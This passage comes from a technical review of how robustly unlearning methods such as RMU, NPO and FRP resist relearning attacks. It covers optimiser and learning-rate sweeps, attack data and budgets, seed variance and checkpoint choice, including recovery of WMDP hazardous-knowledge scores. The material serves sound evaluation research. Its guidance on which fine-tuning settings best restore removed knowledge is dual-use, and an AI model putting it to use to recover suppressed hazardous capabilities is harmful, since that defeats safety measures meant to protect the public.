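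SGD takes tiny steps when gradients are small. AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, so its steps stay close to the learning rate η however small the gradients are. Adagrad starts like AdamW, but its divisor keeps growing. If the gradients stay about the same size, step t is about η/√t long, so step 100 is about a tenth as long as the first.

Chen and colleagues ran five optimisers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. SGD left the RMU model at 0.035, and SGD with momentum, which takes larger steps when successive gradients agree, did no better. Adafactor reached 0.088 but cut utility to 0.274. AdamW gave the 0.134 already in the table. Adagrad reached 0.597 with utility intact, presumably because its steps soon became too small to damage the model.

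This test can't establish their conclusion that the optimiser matters more than the learning rate, because it tried each optimiser at only one learning rate. That rate was apparently far too low for SGD and well above the best value for AdamW. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, AdamW did slightly better than Adagrad did in this test. The sweep does show that the attack can fail completely when a reimplementation copies the published learning rate but uses a different optimiser.

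### Longer attacks and larger steps

With AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the RMU model's extraction strength rose from 0.461 after one epoch to 0.792 after three, 0.936 after five and 0.999 after ten. Its utility never fell below its value before the attack. After ten epochs, extraction strength reached 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP, so neither withstood the longer attack.

Some of this is new learning, because the attack data contain the test answers. The control model rose from 0.060 to 0.365 after ten epochs. In the Shrink-and-Heal experiments, a TOFU model of the same size scored only 0.684 before any unlearning, so 0.999 probably includes a good deal of new memorisation. The unlearned models still ended far above the control, and that gap is better evidence of surviving knowledge than their scores alone.

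The learning-rate and duration sweeps overlap in a useful way. Ten epochs at 10⁻⁵ and one epoch at 10⁻⁴ have the same learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which is a rough measure of how far an attacker could move the weights. For the RMU model, the two routes compare as follows, again with extraction strength before utility:

| Learning rate × epochs | One epoch at a higher rate | More epochs at 10⁻⁵ |
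|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.611 / 0.592 | 0.649 / 0.594 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.358 / 0.550 | 0.936 / 0.596 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.134 / 0.445 | 0.999 / 0.587 |

When the product of step size and number of steps is smallest, it hardly matters whether the attacker takes many short steps or a few long ones. At the largest product, the attack appears to fail with a few long steps but achieves complete extraction with many short ones. A gradient is only reliable close to the point where the optimiser computed it, so short steps can follow the loss downhill where long ones overshoot. The short steps take ten times as much computation, but that is a minor obstacle for a model of this size.

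Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, try to turn an attack budget into a guarantee. They track the margin of a forgotten answer:

margin = log p(correct token) − log p(most likely wrong token)

A positive margin means that the correct token is the model's first choice. For an attack of N steps, each no longer than ηH, they prove a bound of the form

rise in margin ≤ ηNGH + ½Lη²NH² + a small constant,

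where G is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere the attack can reach and L limits how fast that slope changes. If unlearning has pushed the margin down by more than this amount, no attacker within the budget can bring it back up.

The bound holds in practice but is too loose to certify a model. Yin and colleagues compared it with the actual rise in the margin on three models during a 20-step attack. The bound allowed rises of 12,641, 335 and 53, while the actual rises were 102, 7.2 and 1.0. They acknowledge that the bound is loose and rely on attacks rather than the theorem as evidence of robustness. The calculation assumes that every step raises the margin as steeply as possible, but much of the movement in a real attack can do little to raise it, as in the run at 10⁻⁴.

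### What the attacker trains on

Chen and colleagues also varied the attack data, keeping to one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The RMU model scored 0.039 after training on the retain set alone, 0.038 after the forget set alone, 0.037 after paraphrases of the forget set, and 0.087 after a balanced mixture of forget and retain data. Only training on the full forget and retain sets together produced the 0.461 in the first table.

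They attribute the strength of the last attack to its access to the forgotten examples, but the forget-only attack had the same access and recovered nothing. The forget-only attack ran for one epoch over 400 pairs instead of all 4,000, so with equal batch sizes it took a tenth of the steps. Extra steps alone don't suffice either, since the attack on the 3,600 retain pairs also failed. An attack on this RMU model seems to succeed when it has both the forgotten material and enough steps. A ten-epoch attack on the forget set alone would help to separate the two effects, but the sweep doesn't include one.

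Even that conclusion is about one saved model. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues applied the same three attacks to a different RMU checkpoint, made for the same task from the same kind of model. Its score rose from 0.056 to 0.291 under the retain-only attack, 0.420 under the forget-only attack and 0.701 under the combined attack. The FRP scores in the two sets of experiments differ by at most 0.001, so the attack itself seems to have worked in the same way. Settings that fail against one RMU model can therefore be quite effective against another.

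Fine-tuning on retain data may do little to reverse unlearning because of how gradients work in a linear layer. The gradient for a weight is the error signal at its output multiplied by the value of its input. If an input is zero throughout the retain set, fine-tuning on that set can't change the weights attached to it, so the changes unlearning made to those weights remain. Chen and colleagues point out that this protection weakens once the attacker has forget data, which activates those inputs again.

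Their results for the 3-billion-parameter model fit this account. After the model had unlearned 5% of the authors, the retain-only attack raised RMU's extraction strength by 0.019, the smallest rise among six methods. The combined attack raised it by 0.678, the largest. A paper that ran only one of these attacks would have ranked RMU either best or last, depending on which it ran.

The retain-only attack is weak against some RMU models on TOFU, but an attack of the same kind raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 27.0% to 42.4%. The original model scored 44.6%, so normalised recovery was about 88%.

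Attacks that train and test on the same forgotten answers need a control like the one Chen and colleagues used to separate recovery from new learning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger instead fine-tuned on some of the forgotten facts and tested on the rest. If the two sets are independent, a correct answer in the second set can't have come from the attack data. Later studies have adopted the same design.

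### Different data need different learning rates

One of them, *Erase or Hide?* by Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), attacked 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. Its main benchmark, FaithUn, tests knowledge of real facts about 200 celebrities. In the "harmful" attack, the attacker fine-tunes the model on 10% or 30% of the forget set, and the test uses the rest. In the "benign" attack, someone fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers unrelated to the forgotten facts.

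Yang and colleagues searched for damaging learning rates on models unlearned with gradient ascent or a variant that also trains on the retain set. The harmful attack did the most damage at rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the benign attack between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. They then tried three rates for each attack on every model and reported the highest score.

No explanation is given for the tenfold difference, but the two kinds of data may be the reason. An example from the forget set trains the model to give the kind of answer that unlearning suppressed, so even a fairly large update helps the attacker. Alpaca examples contain none of the facts, so they can help only by disturbing the suppression, and a large update may overwrite the facts as well. The benign attack also has many more examples, so smaller updates can add up to a similar overall change.

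Yang and colleagues' account of unlearning makes this plausible. For each neuron, they multiply its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. The product is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against it. After most unlearning methods, the supporting neurons had changed less than the opposing ones had grown, so the methods had mostly added suppression on top of the knowledge. Such a model needs little new information to recover, although the evidence rests on a single way of attributing answers to neurons.

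The differences between methods can also explain why the best learning rate for the attack varies. FRP sets weights to exactly zero, whereas RMU and NPO make small changes to many weights, so there is no reason to expect the same learning rate to undo both. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, attacks on RMU, NPO and FRP all recovered the most knowledge at learning rates above 10⁻⁵, the highest that Yang and colleagues tried. The two studies used different models, data and attack lengths, so this doesn't prove that Yang and colleagues' search stopped too low. But a search on two closely related methods is a weak basis for setting the range for all the others.

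The size of the recovery is also uncertain, because the test set is small and random guessing can raise the score. The FaithUn forget set is 5% of 664 questions, or about 33, and the tester kept only those that the unlearned model answered wrongly. Each test question is therefore worth at least three percentage points. The questions have three options, so a model that started guessing at random would go from 0% to about 33% without recovering any knowledge. All the benign-attack scores for Llama lie between 13% and 33%, so they are not evidence of recovery. The harmful attack gives stronger evidence, with scores of 68% for gradient ascent and 53% for RMU after training on a tenth of the forget set, or about three examples.

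On TOFU, Yang and colleagues measured how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced. Of the six methods they tested under both kinds of attack, RMU had the lowest score after the benign attack (20.3%, about what a randomly chosen wrong answer gets) and the highest after the harmful attack with 10% of the forget set (88.0%). This agrees with the reversal Chen and colleagues found on their 3-billion-parameter model using different attack data and a different score.

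### How unlike the budgets are

The attacks discussed so far all count as relearning attacks, but they allow the attacker very different resources:

| Study | Attack data | Length | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, main tests | Retain set, forget set or both | 1 epoch | AdamW at 10⁻⁵ for every model |
| Chen and colleagues, duration sweep | Both sets, 4,000 pairs | Up to 10 epochs | AdamW at 10⁻⁵ |
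| Yang and colleagues, harmful attack | 10% or 30% of the forget set | Highest score during retraining | Best of 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ |
| Yang and colleagues, benign attack | 1,000 Alpaca examples | Highest score during retraining | Best of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ |
| Yin and colleagues, main tests | 20 forget examples | 20 steps | Two attacks for every model: LoRA of rank 8, and all weights |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, revised TAR tests | Biosecurity and related texts | 500 steps in the standard attack | Average over many attacks |
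| Qi and colleagues, TAR reruns | TAR's attack data | 1,000 steps | Original and modified schedules, five runs each |

The model sees 40,000 examples, counting repeats, in Chen and colleagues' longest attack, but only 20 in each of Yin and colleagues' main tests. These smaller attacks still recovered a substantial part of the wording of TOFU answers for all fourteen unlearning methods in the comparison. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because a step on a forgotten answer may have quite a different effect from a step on a general instruction.

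The figures also reflect different assumptions about the attacker. An attacker with twenty examples might be someone who has found a few leaked records. Someone with the entire forget set would hardly need to extract the answers, so Chen and colleagues' combined attack is more useful as a stress test than as an example of a likely theft. The Alpaca attack involves only a customer who fine-tunes a model for another purpose, without trying to recover the forgotten data.

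### One attack for every model, or one tuned to each

Testers differ in whether they keep the attack fixed. Chen and colleagues' main comparison uses the same attack settings for every model. This takes little compute, lets other teams repeat the test exactly, and stops developers from tuning the attack harder against a rival's method than against their own.

But the same settings do not attack every model equally hard. At Chen and colleagues' fixed rate of 10⁻⁵, extraction strength rises by 0.426 for RMU and 0.052 for NPO, a ratio of about eight. With the most effective of the five rates for each model, the rises are 0.576 and 0.185, a ratio of about three. RMU is the weaker method in both cases, but NPO looks nearly immune only at the fixed rate.

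Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, give a further reason to doubt that a tester can choose suitable settings from a method's name. Their framework measures unlearning's effect inside the model by averaging each weight's squared gradient over a collection of texts and comparing the result before and after unlearning. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed this quantity by 7.05% on hazardous texts and by 0.24% on general ones. Two other methods, ATU and RSV, changed it by only 0.03% on the hazardous texts, and the model still predicted those texts as well as before.

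A relearning attack on such a barely altered model would have little to recover, so the small rise would not be evidence that the method works. Ataee and Triantafillou also found that methods move between categories, which range from barely any change to widespread damage, when the base model or the benchmark changes. Settings tuned on one RMU model may therefore work poorly on another, as the two RMU checkpoints in Chen and colleagues' paper suggest.

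Yin and colleagues combine the two approaches by running the same two attacks on every model in their main table and adding stronger attacks in further tests. One of the two attacks uses LoRA of rank 8, and the other updates all the weights. Their defence, Margin Calibration, briefly trains a model further after unlearning, and it keeps lowering the margins of forgotten answers after other methods stop. They measure ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on forgotten questions that were not in the attack data.

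For five methods, the average score after the standard LoRA attack was 0.439 without Margin Calibration and 0.184 with it. An attack meant to be stronger used LoRA of rank 32, which trains four times as many added parameters. It lowered the first average to 0.406 and raised the second to 0.257, so the defence's advantage shrank from 0.255 to 0.149. An attacker choosing between the two would therefore have done best with the larger attack against the defended models and the standard one against the others.

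Testing an attack with only one number of examples can be misleading. After RMU and Margin Calibration, one model scored 0.029 when the attacker had 20 examples and 0.026 with 50, but 0.320 with 100. That is not far below the 0.429 of the RMU model without Margin Calibration. Margin Calibration had also reduced this model's utility to 0.000, so it may have resisted the smaller attacks only because it could not answer, and the longer attack may have partly restored that ability.

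Input attacks can be just as uneven across unlearning methods. Yin and colleagues trained a sequence of 100 artificial input vectors without changing the model's weights. Among the five methods without Margin Calibration, this attack recovered almost nothing from NPO (0.039) but a lot from SimNPO, a simplified relative of it (0.441). The standard LoRA attack scored 0.348 on the NPO model and 0.458 on the SimNPO model, so NPO's resistance to the input attack is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

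An attack designed for a particular defence can be weaker than a general one. Yin and colleagues built an attack that directly raises the margin their method lowers. It averaged 0.154 across the defended models, compared with 0.179 for ordinary relearning. A tester who ran only the specialised attack would have overestimated the defence.

Whether to use a fixed or a tuned attack depends on how the success rate will be used. A company that wants to know whether its customers will accidentally restore forgotten data should test ordinary fine-tuning settings, since customers choose settings to suit their own task. If anyone can download the weights, an attacker can try many settings and keep the best result, so a fixed attack gives only a lower limit on what can be recovered. Yang and colleagues' procedure is a reasonable compromise because it tries the same list of settings on every model and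 uses the worst case for each, though the list has to include low enough and high enough values to find that worst case.

### When the ranking survives

Chen and colleagues test 18 distinct settings across four sweeps and discard those in which no method's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10, reasoning that an attack that recovers nothing from any method can't be used to compare methods. Across the remaining eight, extraction strength varies widely, from 0.358 to 0.999 for RMU, but the attack always recovers the most from RMU, then NPO, then FRP.

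In at least seven of the ten discarded settings, RMU has the lowest score of the three models. This happens with the smallest learning rate, both versions of SGD, and four of the weaker choices of data. A weak attack leaves the scores mostly unchanged, and RMU's score was the lowest before the attack. Two teams could therefore publish opposite rankings of the same three models, and the team with the weaker attack would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

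The rule for discarding settings is sensible, but its outcome depends on which methods are compared. AdamW at 10⁻⁴ fails by 0.001 because RMU's score rises by only 0.099. The main setting, 10⁻⁵ for one epoch, passes only because of RMU's score. If Chen and colleagues had compared just NPO and FRP, whose scores rise by 0.052 and 0.058 at that setting, their rule would have discarded it.

Whether NPO or FRP looks more robust at this setting depends on whether a paper reports the final score or the increase. FRP ends with the lower score, 0.120 against 0.137, but it started lower and its score rises slightly more. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, FRP is lower on both measures. However, FRP's utility is well below that of the other two, so some of its advantage may come from a less capable model.

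Changing the attack also changed the ranking of the defended models in Yin and colleagues' tests. Under the standard LoRA attack, the SimNPO model with Margin Calibration scored 0.025, by far the lowest of the five. Under LoRA with rank 32, it scored 0.272, the second highest. Margin Calibration improved every method under both attacks, so the conclusion that it helps is much more reliable than any ranking of the defended models.

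## Which random seeds matter, and by how much?

In the TAR reruns, a new order of the attack data was enough to turn a failed attack into a successful one. Random numbers also enter at three other points between the original training and the published rate, and different people control them:

| Seed | What it changes | Who can draw it again |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Initial weights, if the model starts from scratch, and the order of the training data | The developer |
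| Unlearning seed | Order of the forget and retain examples, and any random target, such as RMU's random vector | The developer |
| Attack seed | Order of the attack data, and the starting values of the matrices LoRA adds | The attacker |
| Sampling seed | The noise from which an image model starts, or the tokens that a language model draws | Anyone who can send a prompt |

Which seeds matter depends on the experiment. A language model prepared for TOFU starts from published weights, so its training seed mainly changes the order of the examples. If a model always picks the most likely next token, the sampling seed has no effect.

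### Seventy-five trained models

Researchers usually repeat the steps that need little compute. A typical evaluation takes one trained model and runs the unlearning method on it three, five or ten times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested whether one trained model is enough. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, with 75 training seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained model. The images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of object, and CIFAR-20, which groups the same images into 20 broader classes.

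Their main score is forget accuracy, the share of test images from the removed class that the model still labels correctly. They ran no attacks, so the results show how much unlearned models differ before any attack.

The variance of such a score has two parts:

total variance = σ²_train + σ²_unlearn

To get the first part, average the score over all unlearning runs on each trained model, then take the variance of those averages. The second part is the variance between unlearning runs on the same trained model, averaged over the trained models. With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the overall mean has

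variance of the mean = σ²_train / I + σ²_unlearn / (I × J).

J appears only in the second term. More unlearning runs can shrink that term to almost nothing, but they leave σ²_train / I untouched.

UNSIR, a method that first damages the model's grasp of a class and then repairs the rest, makes a good example. When it removed a whole class, the training part of the variance was 38.6 on average and the unlearning part was 22.9, in squared percentage points. Putting these into the formula gives:

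| Trained models | Unlearning runs on each | Standard deviation of the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 |

Ten unlearning runs spread across ten trained models estimate a method's attack success rate far more precisely than a thousand runs on one model. The usual practice is to train one model and repeat only the unlearning, which hides the variation between trained models. With ten unlearning runs on one model, a team would report a standard error of about 1.5 points when the real uncertainty about the method is 6.4.

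Some methods have no unlearning seed. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, and repeated runs on the same model should give the same result. Results from the original code did vary, because it averaged the gradients in each batch before squaring them, while the method calls for squaring each example's gradient first. The results therefore depended on which examples shared a batch.

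Lanyon and colleagues corrected this, and the variation between unlearning runs disappeared. But the variance in forget accuracy from training rose from 0.119 to 455, a standard deviation of 21 points. This may be because they kept the settings chosen for the old code, so a well-tuned version of SSD would probably not vary by the same amount.

Training seeds don't always cause most of the variance. One exception is Random Labels, which fine-tunes the model on the forget images with wrong labels. When the task was to remove a narrow class from within a broader one, the unlearning seed contributed 43.4 to its variance and the training seed only 7.2. When the task was to remove a whole class, neither seed affected its forget accuracy, probably because it reached zero every time. A method that is stable on one task may therefore not be stable on another.

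For a fixed number of unlearning runs, it is always at least as good to spread them over more trained models. The only reason to run several on each is that training costs more. Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number per model:

J = √( (σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning and testing) ), rounded up.

For UNSIR, this comes to about three runs per model. Estimating its forget accuracy to within ±1 point with 95% confidence would then take about 184 trained models. Few teams could train that many, but by the same formula, five models with three runs each would give an error bar of about ±6 points, which would at least reflect the real uncertainty.

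A smaller experiment with language models supports the same conclusion. Lanyon and colleagues trained five TOFU models from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and applied the unlearning methods in OpenUnlearning once to each. With gradient ascent, both utility and forget quality varied widely across the five models. The spread in utility is the better evidence, because forget quality is a p-value from a comparison with the retrained model, and p-values vary a lot by chance. With only one unlearning run per model, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the training seed from that of the unlearning seed. Training each model took only about ten minutes, so training time is a weak reason to use just one.

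The split extends naturally to attacks. With K attack runs on each unlearned model and L outputs sampled for each prompt after each attack, the variance of the mean becomes

σ²_train / I + σ²_unlearn / (I × J) + σ²_attack / (I × J × K) + σ²_sampling / (I × J × K × L).

Qi and colleagues' reruns on TAR used five attack seeds on one released checkpoint. That is the right design for testing whether the released model is safe, but it shows little about how a model trained with TAR from a different seed would fare.

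### Ten seeds and a 34-point spread

Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) present *SUPREME*, a software framework for repeating unlearning experiments. They used ten seeds on a face-recognition dataset of 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities. In one test, they removed a random 0.1% of the training images, and the Random Labels method on a ResNet-18 scored −48.89 ± 34.03 percentage points.

This figure is the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten photographs minus that of a model retrained without them, not an attack success rate. The retrained model can often still recognise a face from the person's other photographs, while Random Labels has trained the unlearned model to get the forgotten ones wrong. The negative average therefore means the method usually lowered accuracy too much. With a standard deviation of 34 points, a team that used one seed could easily have reported a gap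 of 15 points or one of 80.

Each seed changed the initial weights, the order of the data, the choice of images to forget and the random labels together, so the experiment can't show how much of the spread each one caused. The small forget set also makes the score noisy. At 0.1% of the dataset, it has about 18 images, so each image changes accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. If the results on 18 images were independent coin tosses, one model's accuracy would have a standard deviation of 11.8 points, and the gap between two models would have one of 16.7 points. That would account for about a quarter of the observed variance (16.7² / 34.03² = 0.24), so the size of the forget set doesn't seem to be the main cause.

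Another result suggests that some of the training runs went wrong. The simplest baseline trains the model further on the retained images. Its accuracy on ordinary test images, again compared with the retrained model, had a standard deviation of 15.25 points in this test, but 0.11 when the forget set was a whole identity. Leaving out 18 photographs should hardly affect ordinary accuracy, so unstable ResNet training may account for much of the ±34.

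The larger Vision Transformer's baseline showed no such instability (0.12 points), but SSD on that model still gave −55.00 ± 37.99 on the forgotten images. Random Labels gave 0.00 ± 0.00 on both architectures when it removed whole identities.

### Why the starting model matters so much

Two models that behave almost identically can diverge once unlearning begins. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They apply gradient ascent to two linear regression models that learned the same data in different orders.

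Each step adds to a model's weights θ a multiple of Xᵀ(Xθ − y), where X holds the forget inputs and y their correct outputs. Subtracting one model's update from the other's removes y, which leaves only the difference between the two sets of weights. Along any one direction (strictly, an eigenvector of XᵀX),

difference after t steps = (1 + 2ηλ/k)ᵗ × difference before unlearning,

where η is the step size, k is the number of forget examples and λ measures how strongly those examples point in that direction. If the factor in brackets is 1.1, the difference grows 117-fold in 50 steps. Both models move away from the forgotten data, but they also move away from each other, so eventually they can't both match the retrained model.

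The theorem is about the order of training stages, but this step of the proof only requires the starting weights to differ, so the same growth should apply to differences caused by the training seed. It is less clear how far the result applies to real unlearned models, because the proof covers gradient ascent on a linear model. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that train on retain data as well, and that training may reduce the difference between the two models.

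They found a similar dependence on training history in language models. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages that taught the models to follow instructions, recall facts about TOFU's invented authors, do arithmetic, and refuse unsafe requests. They tried the refusal stage in each of the four positions, and after each full sequence they made the models unlearn the refusals.

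For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first and by 2.9 when it came last. With NPO, the figures were 2.2 and 0.7. Refusals learned last were the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Unlearning also affected arithmetic accuracy, and in the two largest models that change differed by more than 20 points between training orders.

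Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama two phrasings of the same unwanted answer and then unlearned one of them. Only that phrasing became unlikely in four of six training orders, while both became unlikely in the other two. An attack that uses reworded questions would presumably look much stronger against the first four models than against the other two, although the unlearning method was the same.

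These experiments used one model for each order, so seed variation may explain some of the differences. Training history could also help explain why, after the same forget-only attack, one of Chen and colleagues' RMU checkpoints had an extraction strength of 0.038 and the other had 0.420, but nobody has tested that.

### How far a rate moves by chance

Even with every model fixed, a success rate measured on a limited number of prompts is only an estimate. For a true rate p and N independent prompts,

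standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N ).

At a 50% success rate on 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 points, so the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors is about ±10 points. A comparison is less certain because both rates have an error, and two attacks tested on separate sets of 100 prompts could differ by 14 points through chance alone.

Some published test sets are far too small to separate methods with similar scores. Yang and colleagues' harmful attack on FaithUn scored 68% against gradient ascent and 53% against RMU, on no more than about 33 questions. Each figure is uncertain by at least 16 points, so the 15-point gap is too small to rank the two methods.

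The effect of the seed is easier to study in image models, because anyone can redraw the starting noise. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) took 200 prompts from the nudity section of the Six-CD benchmark and generated one image per prompt with the benchmark's fixed seed, then twenty per prompt with different noise. Nobody had optimised these prompts against the models, so the results are failure rates, not attack success rates.

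The table shows the images that the NudeNet classifier flagged for four methods. RECELER adds small "eraser" modules to the model, while ESD, ACE and EAP fine-tune it.

| Method | One seed (200 images) | Twenty seeds (4,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| RECELER | 7 (3.5%) | 251 (6.3%) |
| ESD | 9 (4.5%) | 212 (5.3%) |
| ACE | 11 (5.5%) | 227 (5.7%) |
| EAP | 21 (10.5%) | 395 (9.9%) |

RECELER beats ESD with one seed but loses to it with twenty. The one-seed lead is not meaningful, because it is one percentage point with a standard error of two points, and two equally good methods would differ by at least one point about 60% of the time.

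The twenty-seed gap is 0.98 points. Some prompts fail far more often than others, so the 4,000 images are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.52 points and put the gap at 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional significance threshold of 1.96.

Komaei Koma and colleagues' main results, which use a different classifier, allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. ESD failed on 28 of the 200 prompts with the fixed seed and on 510 of the 4,000 images. Among the 172 prompts that had passed, 7% of the new images failed, or about 241. The other 269 failures must have come from the 28 prompts that had already failed once, which is 48% of their images. The difference between 48% and 7% gives a correlation of about 0.41 between images from the same prompt, and so

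effective number of images = 4,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.41) ≈ 455.

With that correction, ESD's lead over RECELER in the NudeNet counts shrinks to about 0.6 standard errors. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this figure suggests because both methods faced the same prompts, but the counts still don't establish which method is better. With the other classifier, ESD has fewer failures on both one seed (28 against 39) and twenty (510 against 693). The twenty-seed gap is about two standard errors even after the correction, which is some evidence that ESD is better.

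Extra seeds don't raise the average failure rate. ESD's failure count rises from 28 to 510 because there are twenty times as many images, while its rate falls slightly, from 14.0% to 12.8%. Extra seeds also can't replace extra prompts. Generating 20 images from each of 200 prompts gives a good estimate of the failure rate on those prompts, but a much less precise one for the wider range of prompts people might use.

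### Where seeds change little

When Komaei Koma and colleagues tested Ring-A-Bell, an attack that constructs prompts to bring back an erased concept, using twenty sampling seeds instead of one hardly changed the success rate. Against ESD, an unlearning method, the attack succeeded on 92 of 200 prompts (46.0%) with one seed and on 45.7% of 4,000 images with twenty. Against EAP, another unlearning method, the rates were 53.5% and 53.1%.

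Relearning attacks can also give fairly stable results across seeds. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) propose CLReg, an extra training term that pushes a model's internal representations of forget examples away from those of retain examples. They attacked SimNPO models trained with and without CLReg by fine-tuning them on 40 forget examples for 64 steps, and measured normalised recovery over the whole attack. CLReg reduced the score by 0.101 ± 0.032 across three seeds, with a reduction for every seed.

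Tang and Khanna use a paired comparison, subtracting one model's score from the other's for each seed. If a seed makes the attack unusually strong against both models, the subtraction removes most of that effect. Pairing can therefore show a consistent difference even when each model's scores vary a lot between seeds.

Three seeds are still very few. If the standard deviation is 0.032, the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to −0.02. CLReg probably slows relearning for SimNPO, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. With NPO, the score rose from 0.068 to 0.077 in what appears to be a single comparison. That 0.009 increase is well within the variation seen for SimNPO, so it doesn't suggest that CLReg makes NPO worse.

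The starting model made a larger difference in the same paper. For the relearning tests, Tang and Khanna repeated their work from publicly released TOFU checkpoints, and SimNPO's overall unlearning score on the 3-billion-parameter Llama fell from 0.713 to 0.688. That 0.025 drop is larger than the gains they report for CLReg with three of the five methods on the 8-billion-parameter model (0.024, 0.021 and 0.016). Public checkpoints make papers easier to compare, but papers that share one also share its training seed, so a result they agree on may still be peculiar to that checkpoint.

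### The average run and the best run

Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of runs. That is the answer to a question about a typical attempt. Someone who runs it five times will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

The figure is 51% with two runs and 97% with ten, even though the model and the attack are the same. This is why Qi and colleagues put so much weight on the most harmful of their five runs.

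The best of several scores also tends to rise with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five runs will average about 52% and the best of twenty about 59%. More runs make the mean more stable, but they keep raising the expected maximum until it reaches a ceiling. A best result is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of runs.

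A few failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack fails five times out of five, its true chance of success could still be as high as 45%, since an attack with that chance would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Twenty straight failures would lower that limit to 14%.

The 83% assumes that every run has the same independent chance of success, but success rates often differ widely between prompts. If half the prompts succeed 60% of the time and the other half never do, the mean is still 30%, but five attempts at each prompt would recover the content for only about half of them (0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) = 0.49).

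In the ESD results, 7% of images failed when generated from prompts that had passed with the fixed seed. If every prompt had the same 7% chance of failing on each image, about 77% of prompts would fail at least once in twenty images. The share would be much lower if a few prompts accounted for most of the failures. Counting the prompts with at least one failure would distinguish these cases, and this is easy to do once the images exist.

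Taking the maximum attack success rate over seeds makes sense only for seeds the attacker can redraw. Someone who has downloaded an unlearned model can try new attack and sampling seeds as often as they like, but they can't change the developer's training and unlearning seeds. To measure the threat from a persistent attacker, a tester should therefore take the highest success rate on each unlearned model and then average over the models. Taking the maximum over training seeds too would describe an attacker who can choose which version the developer releases.

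The attacker must also be able to tell which run worked. This is easy when the output is an image. A tester with the WMDP answer key can pick the best of twenty fine-tuned models by score, but an attacker who lacks the knowledge being tested may not be able to tell a correct answer from a confidently worded wrong one. For hazardous knowledge, the best of many runs may therefore overstate what such an attacker could use.

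## Which checkpoint and which run get reported?

Unlearning methods such as RMU and NPO can each produce many different models. A developer who tries several learning rates, strengths and training lengths gets many unlearned checkpoints and has to pick one. The tester also has to choose, because a relearning attack produces a series of attacked checkpoints whose scores can be reduced to one number in several ways.

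### Same method, same attack, different checkpoint

Chen and colleagues' two RMU checkpoints, one from their main experiments and one from their settings sweeps, gave quite different results under the same attack. So did their two NPO checkpoints of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows results for the attack that ran for one epoch on the forget and retain data together, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Each cell gives extraction strength followed by utility.

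| Model | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, main experiments | 0.056 / 0.577 | 0.701 / 0.601 |
| RMU, sweeps | 0.035 / 0.581 | 0.461 / 0.587 |
| NPO, main experiments | 0.096 / 0.402 | 0.396 / 0.601 |
| NPO, sweeps | 0.085 / 0.568 | 0.137 / 0.576 |
| FRP, main experiments | 0.062 / 0.408 | 0.121 / 0.488 |
| FRP, sweeps | 0.062 / 0.405 | 0.120 / 0.484 |
| Control, main experiments | 0.060 / 0.593 | 0.070 / 0.589 |
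| Control, sweeps | 0.060 / 0.593 | 0.068 / 0.588 |

Results for FRP and the control barely differ between the main experiments and the sweeps, but NPO's do. Its two checkpoints had similar extraction strength before the attack, which raised it by 0.300 in the main experiments and 0.052 in the sweeps. As a result, NPO looks almost as robust as FRP in the sweeps, but its final score in the main experiments is more than three times FRP's.

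The NPO checkpoint that later recovered more had much lower utility before the attack, which was the only warning sign. It had apparently gone through harsher unlearning. The attack data included the retain set, which restored the model's general ability. Some of the apparent forgetting may have been damage that this training also repaired.

A checkpoint can also have forgotten almost nothing. Sam Pease's *Project Write Up* describes an experiment with public OpenUnlearning checkpoints of the same Llama model. The RMU checkpoint that seemed the obvious choice gave the answers it was meant to forget an average probability of 0.834, compared with 0.881 for the model before unlearning. Pease then checked six other RMU configurations and found one with a probability of about 0.001 and a utility of 0.55.

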